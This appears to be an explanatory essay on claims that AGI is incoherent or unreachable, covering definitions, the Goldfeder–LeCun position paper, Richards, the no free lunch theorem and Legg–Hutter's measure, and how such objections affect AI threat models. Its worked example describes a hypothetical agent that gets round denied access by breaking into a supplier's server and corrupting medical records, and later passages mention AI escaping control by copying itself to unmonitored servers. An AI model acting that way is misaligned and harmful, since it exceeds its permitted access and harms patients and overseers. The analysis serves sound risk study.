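# Arguments that AGI is incoherent or unreachable, and what they mean for AI threat models

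## What AGI has meant, and how an objection to it can affect a threat model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. People who use the term agree on little beyond this definition, and some dispute the definition itself. AI companies name AGI as their goal, and many researchers who fear a catastrophe from AI make it central to their account. Critics object that the term is ill-defined, that no intelligence is general, that nobody can build AGI, that talk of it serves ideology or sales, or that research should aim elsewhere. Whether any of these objections makes a feared outcome less likely depends on how the argument for that outcome uses the term "AGI".

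### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" would destabilise relations between military powers. The people who later spread the term did not know of the paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less controversial title than "Real AI". As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later. In the book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin use the term to "christen" previously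 unnamed research that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term.

The term AGI caught on partly as a protest by researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, according to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). Earlier, in 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with physical objects, the common definitions dropped the physical world, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a similar definition in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where AGI means AI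 as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer tasks. He judges Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, or "jagged" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

While the range of tasks shrank, people came to associate the term with a higher level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI well beyond human level. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks their generality already made them AGI.

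### Three kinds of definition

Most definitions count one of three things: economic output, the breadth of human cognition, or the ability to learn.

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying it requires looking at jobs, so a model that passes every exam but replaces few workers does not qualify.

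In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard. An AI counts as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that person's. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a catalogue that psychologists built from decades of human test results. They give AI models the same sort of tests that people take and score them from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

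François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than as its performance. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) summarise his argument that a developer can raise performance on a known task with enough data or tuning, so high performance reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. By Chollet's measure, a model that has absorbed a million solved problems might score lower than one that knows almost nothing but picks up an unfamiliar game in a few tries.

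These definitions can disagree about the same system, and testing it further won't settle the disagreement. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family that counts task performance supported the claim. The psychometric and learning-based families did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He alone chose and scored the definitions, and he used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results may have changed, but the disagreement comes from what each definition counts. People also claim AGI without defining it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both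 said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes how an AI system's abilities and tendencies, together with the access its circumstances give it, could lead to a specified harm.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent has the ability to find and exploit security flaws. Training has rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it tends to work around obstacles where a cautious employee would stop and ask. It has access to the internet and to stored passwords. When it cannot open a file it needs, it breaks into a supplier's server and causes harm by corrupting the medical records there. If the agent had no internet connection, or reliably stopped when denied access, it would not break into the server. The tendency can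 also belong to a person, such as a thief who controls the agent and intends the harm.

The word "AGI" does not appear in that example. In threat models where it does appear, it can serve four different purposes, and Gubrud's 1997 paper contains all four. He starts by observing that people limit war because they tire, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". If machines replaced them in mines, factories and headquarters, a state could order its war machine into action without delay or resistance. A fully automated production system can also, in principle, copy itself, so two rivals of roughly equal strength would each fear falling behind in a build-up and have a reason to strike first. In this model, governments have the dangerous tendencies and the AI follows their orders.

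In this argument, AGI is first of all shorthand for a set of abilities. Gubrud uses the term for systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. This way he doesn't have to list mining, flying, intelligence analysis and battle planning each time.

Gubrud also uses the word to mark the threshold at which computers go from multiplying what engineers and soldiers can do to running the war machine without them. Extrapolating from the growth of computing power, Gubrud places the danger in the first few decades of the 21st century.

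Finally, AGI is a possible step toward an intelligence explosion, because machines at the human level could help to improve themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of self-improvement in 1964, in a passage that jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. jefftk notes that the forecasting group AI Futures Project now expects such an explosion to begin in 2027.

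OpenAI's charter treats AGI as both a threshold a project can reach and an event whose timing can be estimated. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the company's new principles give AGI less weight than the charter did, though OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions working with "other AGI efforts".

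A threat model may rely on only one use of the word "AGI", so it helps to identify which one. Gubrud himself expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". If he is right, nobody will ever observe a moment when machines become equal to people. The arms race he described could still happen, because it needs machines that take over the work of mines and headquarters, and they can do that one task at a time.

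A small piece of probability theory makes the point general. Suppose that a harm requires abilities A and B, and that AGI, on someone's definition, requires A, B and a good deal more. Then

P(A and B) ≥ P(AGI),

because every world that contains AGI also contains A and B, and some worlds contain A and B without AGI. A critic who shows that AGI is very improbable has not yet shown that A and B are. The inequality fails if the definition of AGI leaves out A or B, so it has to be checked against a particular definition.

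### Five objections that people run together

| Objection | What would have to be true for it to hold |
|---|---|
| AGI is ill-defined | The definitions in use conflict about the same system, and none of them suits the purpose for which people invoke AGI. |
| Nothing is general | No system, the human brain included, has abilities that carry over to new tasks widely enough to earn the word "general". |
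| AGI is unreachable | On some stated definition, a mathematical, physical or practical barrier stops engineers from ever building it. |
| AGI is ideology or marketing | People believe in AGI mainly because the belief serves their interests or their world view, and not because of the evidence. |
| AGI is a bad research target | Research aimed at AGI brings less benefit, or more harm, than the same effort aimed at something else. |

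The first objection matters for lawmaking. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", and Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, holds a similar view. The objection needs to show more than that every mind has limits. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but says some systems are still more general than others. Gopnik's stronger point is that abilities can work against each other. Young children learn quickly because their minds change so fast, but this also makes them poor long-term planners.

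Fletcher and Khan cite Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, as someone who denies that AGI is reachable, and they observe that this denial presupposes some definition of AGI. A critic who says both that AGI has no usable meaning and that it is impossible therefore has to explain what is impossible, or else argue that AGI is impossible under each definition. A more modest claim is often mistaken for the same objection. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI field, argues that making large language models bigger will not produce AGI. His argument addresses only one route to AGI, and others might remain open.

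Gopnik also calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She may be right even if the concept is sound, since companies also use slogans to sell real things. The fifth objection is also independent of the others, and would hold even if AGI were well defined and ten years away. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, says that the term split researchers arbitrarily into those who pursued the grand goal and those whose work looked frivolous beside it, although some of the "narrow" work, such as programs that play games, later helped the whole field.

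### Four effects on a threat model

We can work out how an objection affects a threat model by listing the model's premises, assuming the objection is true, and checking each premise. The objection can make a premise meaningless, make it less probable, weaken trust in the people who assert it, or have no effect on it.

A premise about AGI can lose its meaning when the term is left undefined. Someone who shares the worry in OpenAI's charter might assert that the last two years before AGI will be a race, with no time for safety precautions. Musser reports that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. By others, today's systems still lack essential faculties. "The last two years before AGI" could therefore mean years that have already passed or years that may never come, and nobody can check the premise until the person asserting it chooses a definition. This removes one argument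 for expecting a dangerous race, but it doesn't show that there won't be one. The person can often repair the argument by naming the ability that matters, for instance "the last two years before an AI system can do the work of a laboratory's research staff". If no such substitute supports the argument, the premise has to be dropped.

A premise that becomes less probable keeps its meaning. Gubrud inferred from the growth of computing power that machines would equal human brains within a few decades. Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), answers this style of reasoning directly: scaling laws, the regularities by which more data and computing power yield better models, are in his view empirical trends that have begun to fade. He said so in October 2025, before the models of 2026, and the later evidence may well have gone against him. If he is right, though, Gubrud's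 premise means what it always meant and deserves less confidence. How much the whole threat model then loses is a matter of multiplication, because every step has to happen:

P(harm) = P(abilities) × P(tendencies, given the abilities) × P(access, given both) × P(harm, given all three).

If the first factor falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the others stay the same, the probability of harm by this path also halves. The probability of the same harm by a second path doesn't change. A barrier that only delays the abilities may change little except the timing.

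Some objections reduce trust in the source of a claim. Suppose someone believes AGI is near because Brockman, whose company gains from that belief, says it will come "within the next couple years". Aguilera Briones writes that a criterion from a party that profits by it is "not thereby false" but has lost some of its independence. That remark is about definitions, but it applies equally to forecasts. The premise that AGI is near should then be believed only as far as the other evidence supports it. This leaves very little support for a reader who had only Brockman's word, but changes little for one who relied on outside measurements. Interests do not always encourage exaggeration. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once attached consequences to a declaration of AGI, which may have rewarded delay, though according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) a fixed term has replaced that trigger.

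The software agent example shows how an objection to AGI can leave a threat model's premise unaffected. Even if Gopnik is right that no single kind of intelligence can do everything, the agent still needs only to find a flaw in one supplier's server, and the damage to the records is the same. Aguilera Briones thinks that nobody can judge claims of AGI's arrival until someone settles the definition, but even he exempts research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems, which he says "proceeds without the label".

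A single objection can affect a model's premises in different ways. If AGI is ill-defined, Gubrud's threshold loses its meaning, but his claim about factories that run without workers is unaffected. If no machine will ever replace people in every phase of military operations, the fully automated war machine becomes less likely, but an army that automates most of its logistics and planning would still have removed some of the human restraint he was counting on. The complaint that AGI is a bad research target doesn't challenge any of his premises, because it is advice about what to build. But if enough laboratories took that advice, the abilities in his model might arrive later or not at all.

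## Conceptual arguments: no agreed definition, and no general intelligence

Two of the objections to AGI rest more on reasoning about the concept than on measurement. One is that nobody agrees what the term means, and the other is that nothing is general, not even the human mind. A word can be defective in several ways, and most of them do little to weaken an argument that uses it, but critics sometimes conclude that a term means nothing because people define it differently.

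### Vague, ambiguous, contested or incoherent

A vague term has borderline cases. Nobody can say exactly how many millimetres an hour make rain heavy, but some storms are clearly heavy, and they flood cellars. An ambiguous term, such as "bank", has several meanings, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which one she means.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a harder case, the essentially contested concept. Competent speakers never stop disagreeing about how to apply such a concept, because applying it also means judging what is valuable. Two people can agree on every fact about a country that holds elections and jails journalists, and still disagree about whether it is a democracy.

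An incoherent term, such as "the largest whole number", has a definition that contradicts itself, so nothing could satisfy it. If a threat model depended on someone finding the largest whole number, we could reject it without knowing anything about the world. We can't reject a threat model this way just because one of its terms is vague, ambiguous or contested.

The conflicting definitions are strong evidence that "AGI" is ambiguous. Aguilera Briones compares Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions with the "Levels of AGI" from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which rate a system's performance and breadth separately. He concludes that the three describe "three quantities" rather than giving three estimates of one. He also notes that in 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. In the debate that followed, the two sides largely agreed about what the model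 had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

The definitions are also vague. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, and Aguilera Briones points out that whether a system meets the definition largely depends on those choices.

Aguilera Briones is more cautious in arguing that AGI is an essentially contested concept. He finds four of Gallie's marks of such concepts: "intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many components, new cases can change how people apply it, and the rival parties know that they are rivals. Gallie also required the parties to recognise a shared exemplar, an original case that they all accept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The obvious candidate is the human mind, but several critics deny that the human mind is general. If they are right, or if enough people agree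 with them, the dispute looks less like the one over "democracy", where people contest a shared concept, and more like one over "bank", where they use one word for different things. People could then end much of the dispute by using different words.

How much the lack of an agreed definition matters depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones designed his own criteria for public verdicts, such as whether a contract's AGI clause has taken effect, and a vague definition is nearly useless for that purpose. He grants that it can be rational to accept false alarms from a definition meant to trigger precautions early. Most threat models use "AGI" in roughly this second way, and people can take precautions without first agreeing on an exact threshold.

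None of this shows that AGI is incoherent, which would require showing that the definitions contradict themselves or that nothing could meet them.

### Whether people are general

The most developed attempt is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv. They start from the common idea that an AGI could do everything a human can do, and ask whether humans are general.

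People who call humans generally intelligent may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about, handling objects and thinking abstractly. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that evolution selected those skills because survival depended on them, and that we overlook how narrow the set is because we have those skills ourselves. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess, which people find hard, turned out to be much easier for computers than walking, which people find easy. The same adult no longer seems general when asked to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven.

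People who call human intelligence general may instead mean that a human can specialise in anything, given enough training. Goldfeder and colleagues counter with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. He represents the furthest that human training has reached in chess, yet it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Other animals also do things that humans can't do well, such as echolocation.

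The chess example shows that human adaptability has limits, because at some tasks no amount of practice will bring a person up to the level of a cheap program. But it compares Carlsen with a program that does nothing else. Carlsen can also hold a conversation and cook dinner, and we can't infer from his loss at one task how many others he could learn. The remark that he is not "objectively" good is also odd, because people rate chess programs the same way they rate him, by having them play opponents. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that many people in AI and neuroscience make a similar objection, that humans can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with "machine savants like calculators".

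LeCun had made the argument more bluntly on 15 December 2025 in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", that human generality is an illusion, and that we "suck" at chess because we lack the memory to search many possible moves. He said we seem general because we are general across the problems we can imagine, and cannot imagine the others.

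Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it, is success averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but maintained that the brain is general "in the Turing Machine sense", meaning that its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

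Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two. They say humans are not universally intelligent and cannot adapt to every computable task. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, a real person has limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions.

A short calculation shows how small that fraction is. A rule that turns n yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer has to settle 2^n cases, so there are 2^(2^n) such rules. A memory of m bits has only 2^m possible states, so it can hold at most that many different rules. The share of all rules that it can hold is therefore at most

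2^m / 2^(2^n) = 2^(m − 2^n).

With 50 inputs and a memory of 10^14 bits, about 12.5 terabytes, the share is below 2^(−10^15).

So the claim about the fraction is correct, but it's true of every finite system anyone could build, including the ones LeCun wants to build. Nearly all of those rules are also useless, patternless lists of answers. We can't use the fraction to judge whether humans are more general than calculators, or whether an AI could learn the tasks people care about.

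Hassabis's Turing-machine argument has a similar weakness. An old laptop with unlimited memory and time could also compute anything computable, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. His point about the 747 is better because it is about what people have done with limited brains in limited time. Humans didn't evolve to design aircraft, so the 747 shows that skills can carry over to tasks far removed from the conditions that produced them, though it doesn't show that human intelligence is universal.

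Much of the exchange is about vocabulary. LeCun said in the podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense "because it's really designed to designate human-level intelligence". He objects to calling human-level intelligence "general", but he doesn't deny that machines can reach that level. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports that he said he hates the term AGI and that human-level machine intelligence is possible and desirable. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that in February 2026 he called humans "extremely specialised" and, in the same appearance, described what it would take to approach human-level intelligence "not just in language, coding, or mathematics, but in everything".

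A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes LeCun as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". One participant says this would meet most people's definition of AGI. It would certainly meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, so by their definition LeCun believes AGI is coming. He disagrees with the AI companies about when it will come and which methods will produce it.

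### Three criteria and a table of failures

Goldfeder and colleagues also test existing definitions directly. They say that a useful definition has to be feasible (something could in principle satisfy it), internally consistent (if it claims generality, it has to be general in a meaningful way) and assessable (there has to be a clear way to measure progress). They then give one failure for each entry in a table of definitions:

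| Whose definition | What it requires or measures | Failure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general, and the goal is too narrow |
| Credited to Morris and colleagues | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent | Covers only tasks with economic worth |
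| Hassabis | Pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| Chollet | Efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot produce such performance |
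| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Their environments include everything computable |
| OpenAI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The table gives the same sentence twice, attributing it once to Morris and colleagues and once to OpenAI, whose charter it comes from. The two verdicts don't conflict, because Goldfeder and colleagues say that some definitions fail in several ways and that they highlight only one failure for each. But the table contains six definitions, not seven, and the misattribution suggests that nobody checked it very closely.

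Four of the seven rows get the verdict "not consistent", which is the closest the paper comes to a charge of incoherence. That verdict depends entirely on the label "general", a word OpenAI's sentence doesn't contain. There is no contradiction in saying that an AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The supposed inconsistency appears only when someone calls such a system "general" and a critic insists that the word means "covering everything".

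Chollet's entry shows the problem most clearly. His 2019 paper *On the measure of intelligence* says that human intelligence is "only 'general' in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. But people often use "general" in a limited sense. A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses but provides only medical care. Chollet seems to hold the sensible position that human abilities carry over to many new tasks, within a range set by our evolution and our bodies.

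Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are arguing about semantics. They reply that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal, because people who think humans are general will aim to imitate humans, which is too modest an aim. This may be a good reason to change the goal, but it doesn't show that the existing goal is incoherent.

The objection that AGI is "not feasible" is more serious, and it holds for one definition of AGI. If an AI must do better than any rival at every computable task, the no free lunch theorem rules it out, because no method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. Few people who use the term mean this. Morris and colleagues write of "a wide range of tasks", which a large but finite system might cover. Legg and Hutter's definition gives any agent a score on a scale, so it isn't infeasible just because no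 agent can reach the top.

Critics have therefore shown that "AGI" is ambiguous and vague, and they have a fair case that it is partly contested. The only AI they have shown to be incoherent or impossible is one that excels at everything computable.

### Whether superhuman adaptable intelligence does better

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how fast an agent acquires new skills and learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, but they reject the label "general" and don't want to measure intelligence against human performance.

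Like Chollet's measure, the proposal has the advantage of directing attention to how a system copes with tasks its developers didn't prepare it for. The paper also acknowledges that the proposal points toward research on self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions before it acts.

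However, SAI has trouble with the paper's own criteria. It passes the consistency test mainly by leaving out the word "general". Its scope is still wider than the human-centred definitions in the table, since it includes everything humans can do and more. Supporters of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues could pass the same test by renaming their target "adult-level AI".

On feasibility, the paper says that SAI avoids the difficulty because it requires a system only to learn tasks, not to do them all already. But the no free lunch theorem applies to learning methods too, so no learner can adapt faster than its rivals on every possible problem. The theorem doesn't rule out SAI because SAI covers only human tasks and useful ones. For the same reason, it doesn't rule out AGI defined in terms of human tasks or paid work.

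Assessability is the hardest criterion for SAI to meet. The paper faults OpenAI because testers would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" is also an ever-growing set. Testers would also have to watch the system learn each task. Giving a single figure for adaptation speed also requires weighting the tasks. Suppose system A learns to fold laundry in 1 day and to predict how proteins fold in 30 days, while system B needs 20 days for laundry and 5 for proteins. If the two tasks count equally, B is faster, averaging 12.5 days to A's 15.5. If laundry counts for 80 percent, A is faster, averaging 6.8 days to B's 17.

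The natural way to set such weights is by the usefulness of each task, but Goldfeder and colleagues say that they have not yet defined "utility". They mention economic value and societal agreement as options, and leave the choice to other work because they consider it largely beside their argument. But the choice matters to their argument if it decides which of two systems is more intelligent. Choosing a definition would also bring back the dispute over values that makes AGI look contested.

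The metric also sets no minimum learning speed, so a system that needs a century to learn plumbing might still qualify. And unlike Chollet's measure, it doesn't explicitly correct for the system's prior knowledge.

SAI is thus vague and contestable in much the same ways as AGI. It may still be a good research goal, but the faults the paper finds in AGI aren't by themselves a reason to replace AGI with SAI.

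### What the missing generality does to a threat model

As the software agent example showed, a threat model only requires an AI to be competent at particular things that matter in this world. The agent doesn't have to echolocate or compute patternless functions of 50 inputs. Whether or not humans are general, they have built nuclear weapons, run frauds and overthrown governments, so their kind of intelligence is enough to cause great harm. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about benefits, arguing that AI doesn't have to be general to be groundbreaking, given how useful humans are.

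By its definition, SAI would have every ability that the usual threat models require. Humans can find security flaws, persuade people, design pathogens and carry out AI research, so an SAI could learn to do each of these better than any human. As with AGI, an AI system is at least as likely to have the few abilities a threat model requires as to have the full set. SAI is also a more ambitious goal than the one in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most" economically valuable work.

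It would even make safety testing before release harder. Such tests measure what a system can do at the time. If the system's main strength is learning quickly, the results may be out of date within a week, and it would be more useful to test how fast the system picks up dangerous skills it lacks.

The paper's proposal to build specialist systems could reduce danger. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited resources does better when it concentrates on one field, as AlphaFold did with protein structures, and that training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each of them. They want separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. If developers built only specialists and kept them apart, one step would fail in any threat model that requires a single system to have several abilities.

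But they allow that a single system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one, and they note that some models already work this way. They also expect developers to combine specialists where needed. It makes no difference to someone defending a server whether the attacker is one network or twelve working together.

LeCun himself is not worried (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), but his reasons don't seem to depend on whether AI can be general. He told The Information Bottleneck that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he attributes the 2026 incidents involving rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes, the test environments meant to contain them. The first claim is about an AI's tendencies and the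 second is about its access. Both could be true of a fully general AI and false of a narrow one.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, argues that AI poses low risk because there is no general intelligence. The episode *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards* (Krohn, 2023) lists among its topics why the AGI concept "isn't real" and why AI poses no existential risk. Richards explained his reasoning more fully in an earlier interview with Michaël Trazzi for the podcast The Inside View.

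He began with the no free lunch theorem, which he thought proves that nothing can be good at everything. He granted that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs. For the tasks people want done, he had no proof, only the intuition that a system could be good at a "remarkably wide range of things" without covering them all. He accepted that AI could be as general as a human, and perhaps somewhat more, but he doubted that any one system would fold proteins, manage traffic, invent materials and chat about a grandmother's visit. His best evidence was that language models carried their skills over to related tasks, and that Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, still learned a task better from training in the relevant domain than from training on everything.

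Richards drew two conclusions about danger from this. First, an AI that is very good at writing code might write a better coder, but the new system would be better only at coding, so this would not lead to runaway growth in all abilities. Second, an AI trying to escape human control would have to be good at manipulating people, which is a different skill from programming.

Unlike the argument about Carlsen, this one bears on the premises of a threat model. If abilities really are separable in this way, a system with one dangerous ability is less likely to have the others, and every threat model that requires several of them at once becomes less probable. But this conclusion depends on the factual claim that abilities are separable, which the theorem does not support.

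The claim is weaker now in one respect, because the same language models write both code and persuasive prose. A system that is good only at programming could also escape human control without manipulating anyone, by breaking into a poorly monitored server and running copies of itself there. Richards also acknowledged that a coding AI might generate other AIs that are good at other things. The combined system would then have more abilities, even though each part stayed narrow.

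*Response to Blake Richards* turns this last possibility into a general reply. It takes the "general" in AGI to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. If asked to fold proteins, an AI as general as a capable human would download AlphaFold or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, read the literature and try to invent it. Working out what kind of system would solve a problem, and then building it, may involve similar skills for folding proteins and directing traffic, even though the two tasks have little in common. The post imagines giving the young John von Neumann, a mathematician of exceptional range, a computing cluster and 30 years for each problem in turn.

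Richards had raised a version of this himself when he observed that a society of specialists is good at many things and asked how far anyone would call that an AGI. The post answers that an AI able to call on specialists, and to make new ones when it lacks them, is exactly what people should picture when they hear the term. The argument offers little evidence, because its writer says only that von Neumann might "maybe" succeed, and one unusual person can't show that an AI will have the same skill at building things, or when. It does show that narrow tools and a broadly capable system can exist together, so better specialists are no reason to expect that nobody will build a generalist that uses them.

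Richards also said he would change his mind if systems grew more capable through scale alone, until nobody could find silly behaviour in them however hard they tried. That is a demanding test for a claim about danger, because people make silly mistakes too. An agent that can break into a hospital's supplier can corrupt the records there even if it fails puzzles a child could solve.

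## Mathematical arguments that general or human-level AI is impossible

Richards had only an intuition that no single system could do everything people want done, but other critics claim to have a proof. A sound proof that no machine can match people at most cognitive tasks would show that AGI is unreachable, however much models improve. But a proof covers only the problem it states, which may differ from the problem people care about. One check is whether the same proof would also rule out human intelligence. Another is whether it concerns the worst possible problems or the ones that actually arise. For a threat model, it also matters whether the proof limits the particular abilities that the threat depends on.

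### The no free lunch theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready studied methods that look for the best option by trying options one at a time, as an engineer might test wing shapes. A function f gives every option a score, and there are finitely many options and scores. They proved that for any two methods a and b that never try the same option twice,

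Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, b),

where y is the sequence of scores seen in the first m tries, and the sum runs over every possible function. Averaged over all functions, each method is equally likely to see any given run of scores, good or bad. Whatever a clever method gains on some functions it loses on others, and picking options at random does just as well.

Wolpert had published a similar result about learning the year before. A small example shows how it works. There are 2^3 = 8 rules that label each of three points 0 or 1, from 000 to 111. A learner sees that the first two points are labeled 0 and has to guess the third label. Only two rules fit what it has seen, 000 and 001, and either guess is right under one of them and wrong under the other. The same happens whichever two labels the learner sees.

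Suppose that only the constant rules, 000 and 111, can occur. After two zeros, 000 is the only rule left. A learner that predicts the third label will match the first two is always right, and one that predicts a change is always wrong. The result no longer holds because it depended on counting all eight rules equally.

This can happen even if the other rules are possible. Suppose each constant rule has probability 1/4 and each of the other six has probability 1/12. After two zeros, 000 is three times as likely as 001, so guessing 0 is right three times out of four. A learner only needs an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some patterns over others) that roughly suits its world.

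People would also score no better than chance if every possible rule counted equally. They still learn, so the rules they encounter must be a special subset of the possible ones. The theorem therefore can't show that machines are unable to match people. It does show that every learner needs a bias, and that anyone who promises an AI that can "learn anything" has to specify what kinds of things it can learn, so it rules out only the extreme version of AGI that Goldfeder and colleagues attack.

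The theorem also doesn't limit the software agent from the earlier example. Programmers make the same mistakes repeatedly, such as forgetting to check the length of an input, so an agent that has studied flaws in one program has a good idea where to look in another.

### Universal intelligence and the choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter's measure, from their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*, avoids the no free lunch theorem by giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones:

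Υ(π) = Σ_(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is an agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

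No computer can reach the highest possible score, but people don't reach it either. That score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which would have to carry out calculations no program can complete.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it's written in. The formula therefore needs a fixed language, which theorists call the reference machine. Switching languages often matters little. A translator of fixed length c can convert programs from one language to the other, so K changes by at most about c bits. In this formula, however, a difference of c bits multiplies or divides a weight by 2^c, so a translator of just 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

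The choice of description language can reverse a ranking. Suppose that agent A earns a reward of 1 in a maze and 0 in a card game, while agent B earns 0 in the maze and 1 in the card game. If one language describes the maze in 3 bits and the card game in 5, A scores 2^(−3) = 0.125 and B scores 2^(−5), about 0.031. If another language describes the card game in 3 bits and the maze in 5, the two scores are swapped and B ranks higher.

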